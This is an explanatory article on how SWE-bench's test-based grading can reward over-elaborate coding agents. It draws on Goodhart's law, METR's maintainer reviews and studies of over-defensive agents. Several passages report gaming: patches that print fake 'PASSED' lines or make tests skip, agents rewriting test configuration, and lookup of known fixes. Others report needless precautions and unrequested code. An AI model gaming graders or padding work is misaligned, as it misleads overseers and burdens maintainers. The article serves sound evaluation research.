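# How SWE-bench-style scores can reward over-elaborate coding agents

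## How SWE-bench scores a code change and how a maintainer judges one

SWE-bench is a benchmark for AI systems that write software. Its tasks are bugs and missing features that people reported in popular open-source Python projects, and a system's score is the share of tasks it solves. A program applies the system's change to the project's code, runs a fixed set of tests, and counts the task as solved if all of them pass. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark in *SWE-bench*, with 2,294 tasks from 12 projects. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

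Passing tests show that the code behaves correctly on the inputs tested. They don't show whether the change is small, readable or free of unrequested work, which maintainers also care about. A test-based score could therefore go wrong in two ways. It could fail to penalize excess work, giving a five-line fix and a two-hundred-line fix the same score. Or it could reward excess work, ranking an agent that writes more code and runs more checks above a leaner one. The grading procedure nearly determines whether the first happens, while the second also depends on how agents behave.

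### From a bug report to a benchmark task

An open-source project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and a record of every past change. Someone who finds a bug or wants a feature opens a written ticket called an issue. Someone who has a fix opens a pull request, a proposal to change the repository. A maintainer, who can accept changes into the project and is responsible for looking after them, reviews the proposal and merges it, asks for revisions or rejects it. The change is written as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add in each file.

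To build their tasks, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from the 12 projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. They ran the tests before and after each fix and kept only the tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing. The edits to test files became the test patch, which stays hidden until grading. Everything else became the developer patch, the human fix that the benchmark uses as its reference. The reference therefore leaves out the test edits that each developer made alongside the fix.

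SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), three people rated each candidate task on whether the issue was clear, the tests were fair and an engineer could solve it. This review removed more than two-thirds of the candidates. Most of the remaining tasks are small. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. In the under-15-minute group, the developer's patch changes five lines on average. Nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django.

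In 2023, models wrote their patches in one pass, from files that a search program had selected. Most current entrants are coding agents, which are language models that read a repository, edit files and run commands in a loop until they submit a change. An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its actions and the output it received after each one. A harness is the program that supplies the model's prompt, tools and limits. Brand and Denain, who call the harness a scaffold, report that a custom one raised Claude 3.7's score on Verified from 62.3% to 70.2%, so a score depends on both the model and the harness.

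### One task through the grader

Brand and Denain illustrate how simple many Verified tasks are with one from sympy, a Python library for algebra. A user described a fault and suggested a possible fix, and the annotators estimated that the job would take under 15 minutes. The pull request that closed the issue changed five lines, in a slightly different way from the user's suggestion.

The agent receives the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the developer patch or the test patch. The prompt, tools and limits depend on the harness. *Epoch AI implementation of SWE-Bench*, published by the GitHub user tadamcz, contains the code that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used to run the benchmark in 2025. Its prompt includes instructions to solve an open issue by modifying the code and to call a submit tool when finished, but no guidance on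 how large the change should be, whether to add tests or what style to follow. The agent has a command line, tools for searching and editing files, no internet access, and a budget of one million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

The agent submits its answer by calling a tool that takes no arguments and returns a confirmation that the answer is recorded. If the tokens run out first, the harness takes the repository as the agent left it. The patch is the difference between the repository at the start and at the end. This includes new files, so a scratch script that the agent did not delete can end up in the patch.

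For SWE-bench's own grader, a submission is a record with three fields: the task's identifier, the model's name and the text of the patch. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* prints a sample for another sympy task, number 20590, in which the patch changes one line to make a function catch one more kind of error. (The guide shows it to explain the format and does not present it as a working fix.)

In the Epoch AI code, grading then runs as follows.

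1. The grader takes the repository with the agent's changes in it.
2. It restores the existing test files that the test patch touches to their original state, which wipes out anything the agent did to them.
3. It applies the test patch, so that the files now hold the tests that the project's developers wrote to go with the real fix.
4. It runs the tests in those files and notes the result of each.
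5. It checks the results against two lists. Fail-to-pass tests are the ones that failed before the developer patch and passed after it. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after. The agent's patch has to pass everything on both lists.

SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* explains that the benchmark's own grader evaluates each change in a separate container, a sealed environment with the project's dependencies inside. (The title uses "harness" to mean the grading program, not the harness around a model.) The order of the steps has also varied. Jimenez and colleagues applied the test patch before the model's patch, so the model's edits could in principle alter the tests. Resetting the test files after the agent has finished prevents this.

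A fail-to-pass test checks that the reported problem is gone, and a pass-to-pass test checks that the repair has not broken something else. The median task in the full SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The source code in SWE-bench's *Harness API* computes the share of each type that passes. A task's status is "full" if both shares equal 1, and "partial" if some but not all of the fail-to-pass tests pass and every pass-to-pass test does. Jimenez and colleagues count a task as solved only when every test of both types passes, so a partial repair adds nothing to the headline score. They treat a missing test as a failure. A patch that the grader cannot apply also scores zero.

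The resolve rate is the percentage of tasks solved, so each task on Verified is worth 0.2 percentage points. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), a study of the public leaderboards, identifies the resolve rate as their main measure. Each leaderboard entry has a name, a date, the resolve rate and a link.

Most tasks in Verified are small Python bug fixes. The top score on its leaderboard was 76.8% in September 2025, and *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) reports resolve rates between 64.0% and 89.4% for 18 models. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI has warned that Verified's tasks may increasingly have appeared in models' training data, and it recommends the newer SWE-bench Pro instead. Goel and colleagues also used DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks that ask for new features, in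 five programming languages. The 18 models produced 932 successful solutions in total, a success rate of about 46% if each model tried each task once.

### What the score leaves out

The grader uses a patch and a log of test results, so much of what an agent produces does not affect the score.

The tests an agent writes are the clearest case. If the agent adds them to a file that the test patch also changes, the reset deletes them. If it puts them in a new file, they stay in the patch, but the grader runs only the files in the test patch. Either way, the agent's tests don't affect the score. Goel and colleagues therefore label agents' test edits "ungraded" and count them separately from code.

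The size of a patch does not affect its score either, because the grader does not count lines or compare the patch with the developer's. The Epoch AI code saves a copy of the patch, but only for the log. Documentation, comments, naming and duplicated code have no effect as long as the tests pass.

The three-field record also omits the trajectory, so it doesn't show how many times the agent ran the project's tests or whether it reproduced the bug before changing any code. It also leaves out the closing message in which many agents describe what they did and declare the work complete, so the accuracy of that message doesn't affect the score.

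Unneeded code and extra work can still affect the score indirectly. Unneeded code lowers the score if it breaks a pass-to-pass test in a file that the grader runs. A long trajectory lowers it if the agent exhausts its token budget before finishing the repair. Extra checking may raise it if it leads the agent to a better patch.

The rule that an agent's test files cannot affect the result has a small exception. According to a comment in SWE-bench's code, a patch can print its own "PASSED" lines, for instance from a configuration file that the test program loads automatically. The grader therefore compares the log with the test command's exit status, and discards the run if the command exits with an error but the log contains no failure. It also counts skipped fail-to-pass tests as failed because, according to another comment, a patch that made all of them skip would otherwise score as a full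 solution. These defences against manipulation don't affect an agent that simply writes more than the job needs, and its patch gets the same mark as a lean one that passes the same tests.

### What a maintainer looks for

A maintainer has to read a patch before accepting it and maintain the code afterwards. Jimenez and colleagues chose popular repositories partly because such projects tend to have clear contributor guidelines and good test coverage. Their tasks therefore usually come from projects with written expectations for changes, but the grader enforces only the expectations that the tests capture.

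Hassan and colleagues propose five criteria for a change that is ready to merge. It should meet the whole need behind the request, whereas agents often produce partial fixes that satisfy a narrow set of tests. It should be soundly verified, including with new tests for its own logic. The code should be clean and readable, and should follow the project's style guide. The change should come with a short explanation of the approach and its trade-offs, because reviewing a raw trajectory is impractical. It should also come with a record that lets someone else rerun the checks. These criteria are a proposal for teams of agents that send work to human reviewers, not a survey of what maintainers do, and the last one probably asks for more than most projects expect of a human volunteer.

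SWE-bench's tests cover part of the first criterion, correct behaviour, and little of the rest. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that tests are rarely exhaustive, so a patch can pass them and still miss what the developers expected. The grader does not check house style at all. Projects commonly run automated checks on every pull request, and Hassan and colleagues cite evidence that many patches that pass the unit tests fail these broader checks, because of style problems or regressions the unit tests missed.

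Research on code review treats the size of a change as important, though the list of five does not name it. Goel and colleagues cite Rigby and Bird (2013) and Bacchelli and Bird (2013) for the finding that reviewers favour small, focused changes, and Sadowski and colleagues (2018) for the finding that larger changes take longer to review. They also cite evidence that the size of a change predicts defects. This is the weakest reason to prefer small changes, since hard problems tend to need large changes and would produce more defects anyway. All of these studies predate coding agents, but the time it takes to read a change does not depend on who wrote the code.

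Extra lines are not always a fault. The pull requests behind SWE-bench's tasks all edited test files, and the maintainers merged them. An agent that adds a good test for the bug it fixed is doing what the human developer did, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer may welcome many of the tests agents write. Leftover scratch scripts and guards against inputs that cannot occur are unnecessary. A line count doesn't distinguish them from useful tests, so it is a poor measure of excess by itself.

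Suppose an agent repairs the sympy fault with the right five lines, but also adds a helper function and special handling for two kinds of input not mentioned in the issue. If the tests pass, the grader marks the task as solved, as it would for the five lines alone. The maintainer has to read the additions, decide whether the new behaviour belongs in the project, and either ask for their removal or keep them working through later releases. Hassan and colleagues expect this kind of checking to overwhelm developers once agents submit large amounts of work.

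## Why a pass-or-fail score can favour excess work

The resolve rate is a proxy for something harder to measure, the worth of a change to the people who have to maintain it. Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that a pattern in the data tends to break down once people use it to control something, a remark quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The law is better known in a later form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) credit to Keith Hoskin in 1996 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

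The law suggests that chasing the resolve rate will weaken its link with good code, but not how the code will get worse. Agents under pressure to pass tests might write too much code or too little, depending on the mechanism that weakens the link.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

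Regressional Goodhart happens because no proxy matches the goal exactly. Anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for whatever makes the score differ from the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The effect applies to every leaderboard, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable. Part of the gap is luck. On 500 tasks, a pass rate of 70% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a two-point lead may be due to chance.

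Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising a proxy leads to cases where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality among ordinary answers but not among extremely long ones. SWE-bench plausibly has the same problem. Its tests come from merged human pull requests, so they never had to screen out bloated patches. An agent trained to pass tests may write patches quite unlike the ones in those pull requests.

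Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by increasing something that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. This variant applies when a harness designer copies the visible habits of careful engineers. A developer who understands a bug well may both fix it properly and write many tests, but telling an agent to write many tests doesn't give it that understanding.

Adversarial Goodhart requires someone whose goals differ from those of the person using the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known example is the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A company competing for a leaderboard position has a similar incentive, but an agent can over-elaborate without anyone trying to exploit the score. Over-elaboration also differs from tampering with the grader or looking up known fixes, because an over-elaborate patch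 can pass by solving the task. Jain measured the looking up of known fixes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

### When a score ignores, rewards or punishes excess

Let p be the probability that the agent's patch passes on a given task. The agent's expected resolve rate on a benchmark is the average of p over all the tasks, so excess work in a patch or trajectory can affect the expected score only by changing p. If the work changes p by Δp, it raises the expected score when Δp is positive, lowers it when Δp is negative and leaves it unchanged when Δp is zero.

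The grader never runs the tests an agent adds, so they clearly have no effect on the score. But a score that ignores extra work doesn't limit it either. The amount then depends on other things, such as the prompt or the habits a model picked up from its training text, and can change when they do.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) formalise this case in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*. They define a silent fork as a turn in a trajectory where the agent could take either a proportionate or an excessive action, but every possible action leads to the same probability of success. For example, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit its work or run the test again, and the patch passes either way.

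Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A turn where every action leads to the same expected reward contributes nothing to the training gradient. In general, a turn contributes the sum of ∇π(a)·Q(a) over all actions a, where π(a) is the probability that the model chooses a, Q(a) is the expected reward afterwards, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If Q(a) is the same for every action, it factors out of the sum, leaving the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero. The model's behaviour at that turn can still change, because the model uses the same parameters at every turn and what it learns elsewhere can affect what it does there.

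To study these forks, Luo and colleagues generated 368 tasks from 34 Python and Go repositories. They wrote a checker that flags defensive actions beyond what a task requires, such as rerunning a test that has already passed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, runs containing such actions passed 97.8% of the time, against 96.5% for the rest. On tasks whose instructions didn't say how much checking to do, runs with excessive actions took a median of 1.5 times as long as proportionate runs of the same task. At 316 of the 317 forks they examined, neither the excessive action nor the proportionate one changed the repository. Because nearly every run passed, extra checks had little room to improve the pass rate, and harder tasks might give a different result.

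Excess work can bother users even when it doesn't change the score. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 200 pairs of repository tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same completion test but differ in one fact that determines whether a precaution is necessary. Agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model and harness, even though they had access to evidence against them. Models that completed more tasks did not take fewer unnecessary precautions. In a follow-up study with 20 developers, this behaviour lowered satisfaction by 1.27 points on a five-point scale.

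Extra work can raise an agent's score by making a pass more likely, for instance when a test reveals a mistake that the agent then repairs. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop features in stages, hints at this. Agents passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages where their own checks covered every criterion, and in 42.1% of stages where the checks covered only some. But agents may check everything more often on easier stages, so the gap doesn't show how much the checking itself contributed.

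A score can also reward defensive code directly. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) measures whether agents prevent defects that the task description doesn't mention. Across 11 models, the average score was 14.8%, compared with an ordinary resolve rate of 60.7%. The paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't penalize unnecessary defensive changes. An agent could therefore improve its score by guarding against every failure it can think of, as long as the guards don't break anything.

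Excess work lowers the score when, for example, extra code breaks a regression test. In the silent-fork experiments, a few over-defensive runs by the small model failed on the test tasks. The model had repeatedly run the full test suite, which led it to rewrite the test configuration or run out of time or steps.

An agent's extra work is usually a mixture of these cases, so whether a benchmark rewards excess overall depends on the agent and the tasks. Comparisons between models give only a rough idea, because models differ in many ways besides how much they write. Goel and colleagues found almost no correlation between resolve rate and the share of code that was needed on Verified (−0.10), and a negative correlation on DeepSWE (−0.59).

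### Two invented agents

A small gain in the pass rate can hide a larger loss. In a made-up example, agent A passes 70% of tasks with 10-line patches, and agent B passes 72% with 40-line patches. A correct fix is worth 100 points to the maintainer, and reviewing each line subtracts 0.5 points, whether or not the patch is correct.

| Average per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of correct fixes | 70 | 72 |
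| Cost of review | 5 | 20 |
| Net value | 65 | 52 |

The leaderboard puts B first, but the maintainer is better off with A. If B passed only 70%, as A does, the two would tie on the leaderboard while B's net value fell to 50, and the excess work would have no effect on the score. With B at 72%, the score rewards the excess work, provided that the additional lines produced the additional passes.

B's fixes are worth 2 more per task than A's, but its patches are 30 lines longer, so the agents are equally valuable when reviewing a line costs 2/30, or about 0.067. Below that cost, B is the better agent. The leaderboard ranks them correctly only if the maintainer would read at least 1,500 lines to get one more correct fix. If reviewing a line costs 0.5, the maintainer would read at most 200 lines for that fix, and B would have to pass 85% of tasks to match A.

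The result doesn't depend much on who reads the failures. If the project's own tests filter out every failing patch before review, A is worth 66.5 and B 57.6, and the break-even penalty rises to about 0.092 a line. The assumption that every line carries the same penalty matters more. *PreciseCoder* (2026) supports a penalty that grows with edit size, on the grounds that reviewers must inspect every changed line. But if B's extra 30 lines were tests that the project wanted, their value would reduce the net penalty per line.

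In general, extra work is worthwhile when the gain in pass probability, multiplied by the value of a fix, outweighs the effort of reviewing the additional lines. A pass-or-fail score goes up with any gain in pass probability, so it also favours work that a maintainer would rather not have because the gain is too small to justify the review.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value. The resolve rate fails that condition here, because switching from A to B raises the score and lowers the value. The paper shows that a proxy is usually hackable even if it only leaves out some of what matters, as the resolve rate leaves out the effort of review. If an agent may follow any policy (a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random), a proxy is unhackable only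 when it or the true reward is constant.

### How a score changes agents

A leaderboard score affects agents through how people use it, most directly in training. *PreciseCoder* describes reinforcement learning from unit tests as the dominant approach to post-training code models, which is the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. The model attempts a task, a program runs the tests, and the result becomes the reward. In group-relative training, the model learns by comparing the rewards of several attempts at the same task. If attempts with longer patches pass slightly more often, training can strengthen the habits that made them longer. This can happen with any pass-or-fail test reward, not just one from SWE-bench, because such rewards don't measure excess work.

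Companies also use scores to choose among versions of a model. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) note in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* that benchmarks guide both model selection and training. Selection applies to the whole agent, so if a company releases agent B because it scored 72%, users also get the 40-line patches, even if the extra lines did nothing to raise the score.

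In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of selection, between candidate programs. Agents built entire systems, such as a SQL database, while working against a visible test suite. A hidden suite then tested the same features in combination. Of the three methods tried with Codex, a search that kept the candidate with the best visible score produced the largest gap between visible and hidden results. With OpenCode, a different method produced the largest gap. These gaps measure missing functionality, not excess code, but they show that selecting on a visible score can keep a program with problems the score doesn't capture.

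A team can also tune the harness without changing the model. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Tessl, a vendor in this field, argues for measuring harnesses separately. It reports that the success rate of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, ranged from 58.0% to 79.8% depending on the harness. With differences that large, a team has good reason to try an instruction such as "test every edge case" and keep it if the score improves. If the team looks only at the resolve rate, it won't notice how many lines the instruction adds to each patch.

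### Hedging against hidden tests

One possible reason extra code could raise the score is hedging. An agent that isn't sure what the hidden tests check may write code that covers several readings of the issue. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

Gorinova and colleagues point out that SWE-bench's tests encode one developer's choices, such as which functions exist and how other code calls them. In a standard run, the agent has no way to ask about those choices, so it can either implement the most likely interpretation or try to satisfy more than one.

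Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are three compatible readings. The probability that the tests check the first, most likely reading is 70%, compared with 25% for the second and 5% for the third. Covering each additional reading takes 20 more lines, which add 10 to the review burden at the earlier rate. Adding the second reading is worth 25, so a maintainer might well accept that trade from an agent that can't ask questions. Adding the third is worth only 5, which is less than the added review burden, but it still raises the expected score, as adding the second does.

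Covering several readings of a task doesn't always work, because the readings can conflict. A function can't both raise an error for an empty list and return zero for it. A guard written for one reading can also reject input that another reading treats as valid.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt that states much of this reasoning. It tells the agent to prepare for inputs well beyond the issue's example "because the hidden tests probe exactly those", and lists conditions to check, including empty values, malformed types, very large inputs and unusual text encodings. It also warns against over-engineering and against defensive checks that reject valid cases. Instructions like these can lead an agent to hedge, but the prompt isn't evidence that models learn to hedge from test rewards without them.

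If uncertainty causes the extra work, agents should do less of it when the instructions settle what is wanted. The results of the silent-fork experiments roughly fit this. Four frontier models broke a stated limit on checking in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs, but checked disproportionately in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs when the instructions set no limit. The comparison is approximate because the two rates use different thresholds. Hedging and ordinary instruction-following explain this pattern equally well. Repeating a test also doesn't hedge against another reading of an issue.

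Hedging probably doesn't explain everything, because agents in *ParanoiaEval* often took precautions that the available facts had already shown to be unnecessary. A better test of the hypothesis would keep the bug and the hidden tests the same, vary how precisely the issue describes the desired behaviour, and count the unneeded code agents write for each version.

### When a proxy stays useful

The resolve rate can still be useful despite these problems, because an imperfect proxy can point in the right direction as long as it correlates with what people want. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the score equals the true value plus random noise. Selecting high scorers then gives less true value than the scores suggest, but still more than selecting at random. Gao and colleagues prove the stronger result that if the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed,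 the expected true value always rises with the score.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines when a higher score stops indicating a higher true value. With normally distributed errors, it finds only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If large errors are common enough compared with large true values, it finds a strong form, where score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

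In the two-agent example, the error is the effort of review, and it isn't random. B scores two points higher and writes 30 more lines, or 15 lines per point. A point is worth 1 to the maintainer, so B's higher score means higher value only if the effort of reviewing 15 lines is worth less than 1. If patch length were unrelated to the pass rate, a higher score would mean higher value on average, even if all agents wrote too much.

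Gao and colleagues also showed experimentally that optimizing for a proxy can help at first and then do harm. They used a large reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, as the source of true scores, and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimized a language model's answers against the imitations, the true score rose and then fell. When they did this by generating many answers and keeping the one the imitation scored highest, the true score followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection had moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. A fixed set of tests is not a learned reward model, so resolve rates may not follow the same curve.

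Whether such a decline counts as reward hacking depends on the starting point. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should require a reasonable proxy and set a threshold for the true value. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates such a definition, which it credits to Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) and under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy has a lower true value than a chosen reference policy. With agent A as the reference, moving to B meets that condition because the true value falls from 65 to 52. But if the reference is an agent that passes 40% of tasks with 10-line patches, the true value rises from 35 to 52, so B is an improvement.

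The case for the resolve rate was therefore stronger when agents failed most tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench in 2023 was about 2%. At the invented prices, an agent with that pass rate and 10-line patches would cost more to review than its fixes were worth, and almost any large gain would have justified longer patches. An agent that already passes 90% can gain at most 10 percentage points, and adding 20 lines to every patch would cancel that entire benefit.

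## Passing patches reviewed by maintainers and rerun on stricter tests

The two-agent example used invented review costs. The closest real measurement comes from METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. It asked maintainers whether they would merge patches that had passed SWE-bench's grader, and estimates that they would reject roughly half. A maintainer can reject a patch because it is wrong, is badly written or does too much, and only the last is excess. Other researchers have rerun passing patches on stricter tests, which gives a separate estimate of how many are wrong.

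### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from Epoch AI's runs of GPT-5 and four versions of Claude. The counts per model add up to 265 patches that had passed the grader, and the other 31 appear to be failing patches that METR included as a check.

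METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it was before the fix. The maintainers reviewed it much as they would any pull request. They accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated grader, but METR didn't tell them who had written each one. The blinding was probably imperfect, because maintainers may recognise an agent's style or a human patch that is already in the project. The maintainers also saw several patches for the same task, in separate rounds, so their earlier reviews could have influenced the later ones. METR tested for this by regressing the merge decision on the round number and found almost no effect (0.016 per round, with a standard error of 0.037).

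In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the grader as a rejection, which assumes that the grader never fails a patch a maintainer would accept. The 31 failing patches covered 27 tasks, and METR found only one where the grader had failed a valid patch. But METR did not pick those patches at random, and OpenAI's audits (described below) found many more faulty tests among the harder tasks.

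### Allowing for disagreement among maintainers

Reviewers don't always agree on whether a patch is good enough to merge. To measure this, METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only about 68%, but on average they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor problems.

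METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The grader's scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the grader. After this adjustment, the grader's scores are on average 24.2 percentage points above the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap is 34.9 points (standard error 2.2).

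These two gaps determine the averages behind them. If g is the average pass rate on the grader and m is the average share of tasks on which the maintainers accepted the patch, then g − m = 34.9 and g − m/0.68 = 24.2, which gives an m of about 23% and a g of about 58%. The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed, or 58% after the adjustment, which leaves the 42% that METR describes as "roughly half".

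The adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68% of mergeable patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept an unmergeable one. If they sometimes accept a bad patch, the agents' adjusted scores are too high. The 68% is the human rate, measured on only 47 patches, and METR's standard errors leave out its uncertainty. A rough 95% interval for that rate runs from 55% to 81%. Using those limits instead of 68% gives a gap of about 16 to 30 points, so the gap is real, but its size is less certain than the standard error of 2.7 suggests.

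The gap appears in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there may reflect one person's strictness. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The maintainers' scores were still only about half the grader's.

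The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5, which is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. When METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that led the field when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend ran the other way. These data can't establish that the gap is widening, which would have been a sign of Goodhart's law.

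The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the same merge rates. It fitted several curves, each time leaving out one model and predicting its result from the others. A constant merge rate gave a smaller squared error (0.0100) than a rising line (0.0129). The post concludes that language models had not become better programmers for over a year, but five models are far too few to support such a strong conclusion.

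METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Time horizon by grader | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
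| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR had to extrapolate and treats the individual figures as unstable. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both standards, while GPT-5 ranks second by the grader's standard but ties for last by the maintainers', behind two Claude models that it outranks by the grader's.

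### Verbosity among the reasons for rejection

The maintainers chose one main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't correctly resolve the issue or had bugs. "Breaks other code" meant that it broke unrelated code. "Code quality" meant that the code was verbose, didn't follow the project's standards or had similar faults. This last category therefore includes both needlessly long patches and patches that ignore the project's naming rules, and METR doesn't count the verbose ones separately.

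METR describes how the reasons patches failed changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases where its passing patches didn't fix the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved the share of patches accepted, though more of its unsuccessful patches failed only on code quality rather than failing the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

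Sonnet 4.5 had both the best score and better code than its predecessor, so code quality did not simply get worse as scores went up. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to functional errors.

The study also excluded some excess from the maintainers' review. METR removed leftover debugging files from the patches by hand, except in the first few, where it told the maintainers to ignore them. It reasoned that nobody had instructed the agents to delete such files, but a maintainer would normally have to ask for their removal. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. Both decisions made the agents look better than they would in a normal review.

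The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. These figures would be the closest measure of the review effort in the two-agent example, but METR's write-up doesn't include them.

METR does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after a review. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The study also used one harness and old issues, and the maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks.

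The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and later models may do better or worse. According to Entropic Thoughts, nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for newer models. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility with existing code, into automated tests. Many repairs that passed the functional tests still violated these requirements.

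### An earlier review of 18 tasks

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller precursor, the most common fault in passing patches was that they did too little. *Research Update* used 18 issues from two large projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing library hypothesis. The issues had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' own tests in 38% of its attempts (plus or minus 19 points).

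METR's researchers, who were not maintainers of these projects, then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting or typing problems. Two had other quality problems, a category that includes verbose, brittle and hard-to-read code. One didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

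Four patches are too few for percentages, but over-elaboration alone doesn't explain the mix of faults. The missing tests and documentation are work the agent should have done. The later study didn't penalize missing tests, so it would have left out the most common fault in this one.

In one of the tasks, an agent did write more than the developer. The issue asked for a function that cuts a string without splitting emoji or other combined characters. The developer's function has about 40 lines of code, and the agent's version has about 75, comments included. Some of the difference comes from a separate helper function, which is largely a matter of style. The agent also added three checks that raise an error for arguments of the wrong type. The issue says all arguments should be required, which an agent could read as a request for such checks, but it doesn't ask for them. The developers' tests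 never pass an argument of the wrong type, so the checks couldn't affect the result.

### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the developer changed in the original pull request. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* ran all the test files in each project on the passing patches of three agents, which had resolve rates of 53.0% to 62.2% on Verified. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed a test that the developer patch passed, which lowered the resolve rate by 4.5 points. The study disregarded failures that concerned only coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line.

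It then used a language model to write tests that pass with the agent's patch and fail with the developer's, or the reverse. It found at least one such test for 29.6% of the passing patches. A differing result doesn't prove a patch wrong, because an issue often leaves room for different behaviour. The study examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, with the other 51 undecided. Combining both methods, it estimates that about 11% of passing patches are incorrect, which inflates resolve rates by 6.2 points according to the abstract and 6.4 according to the introduction.

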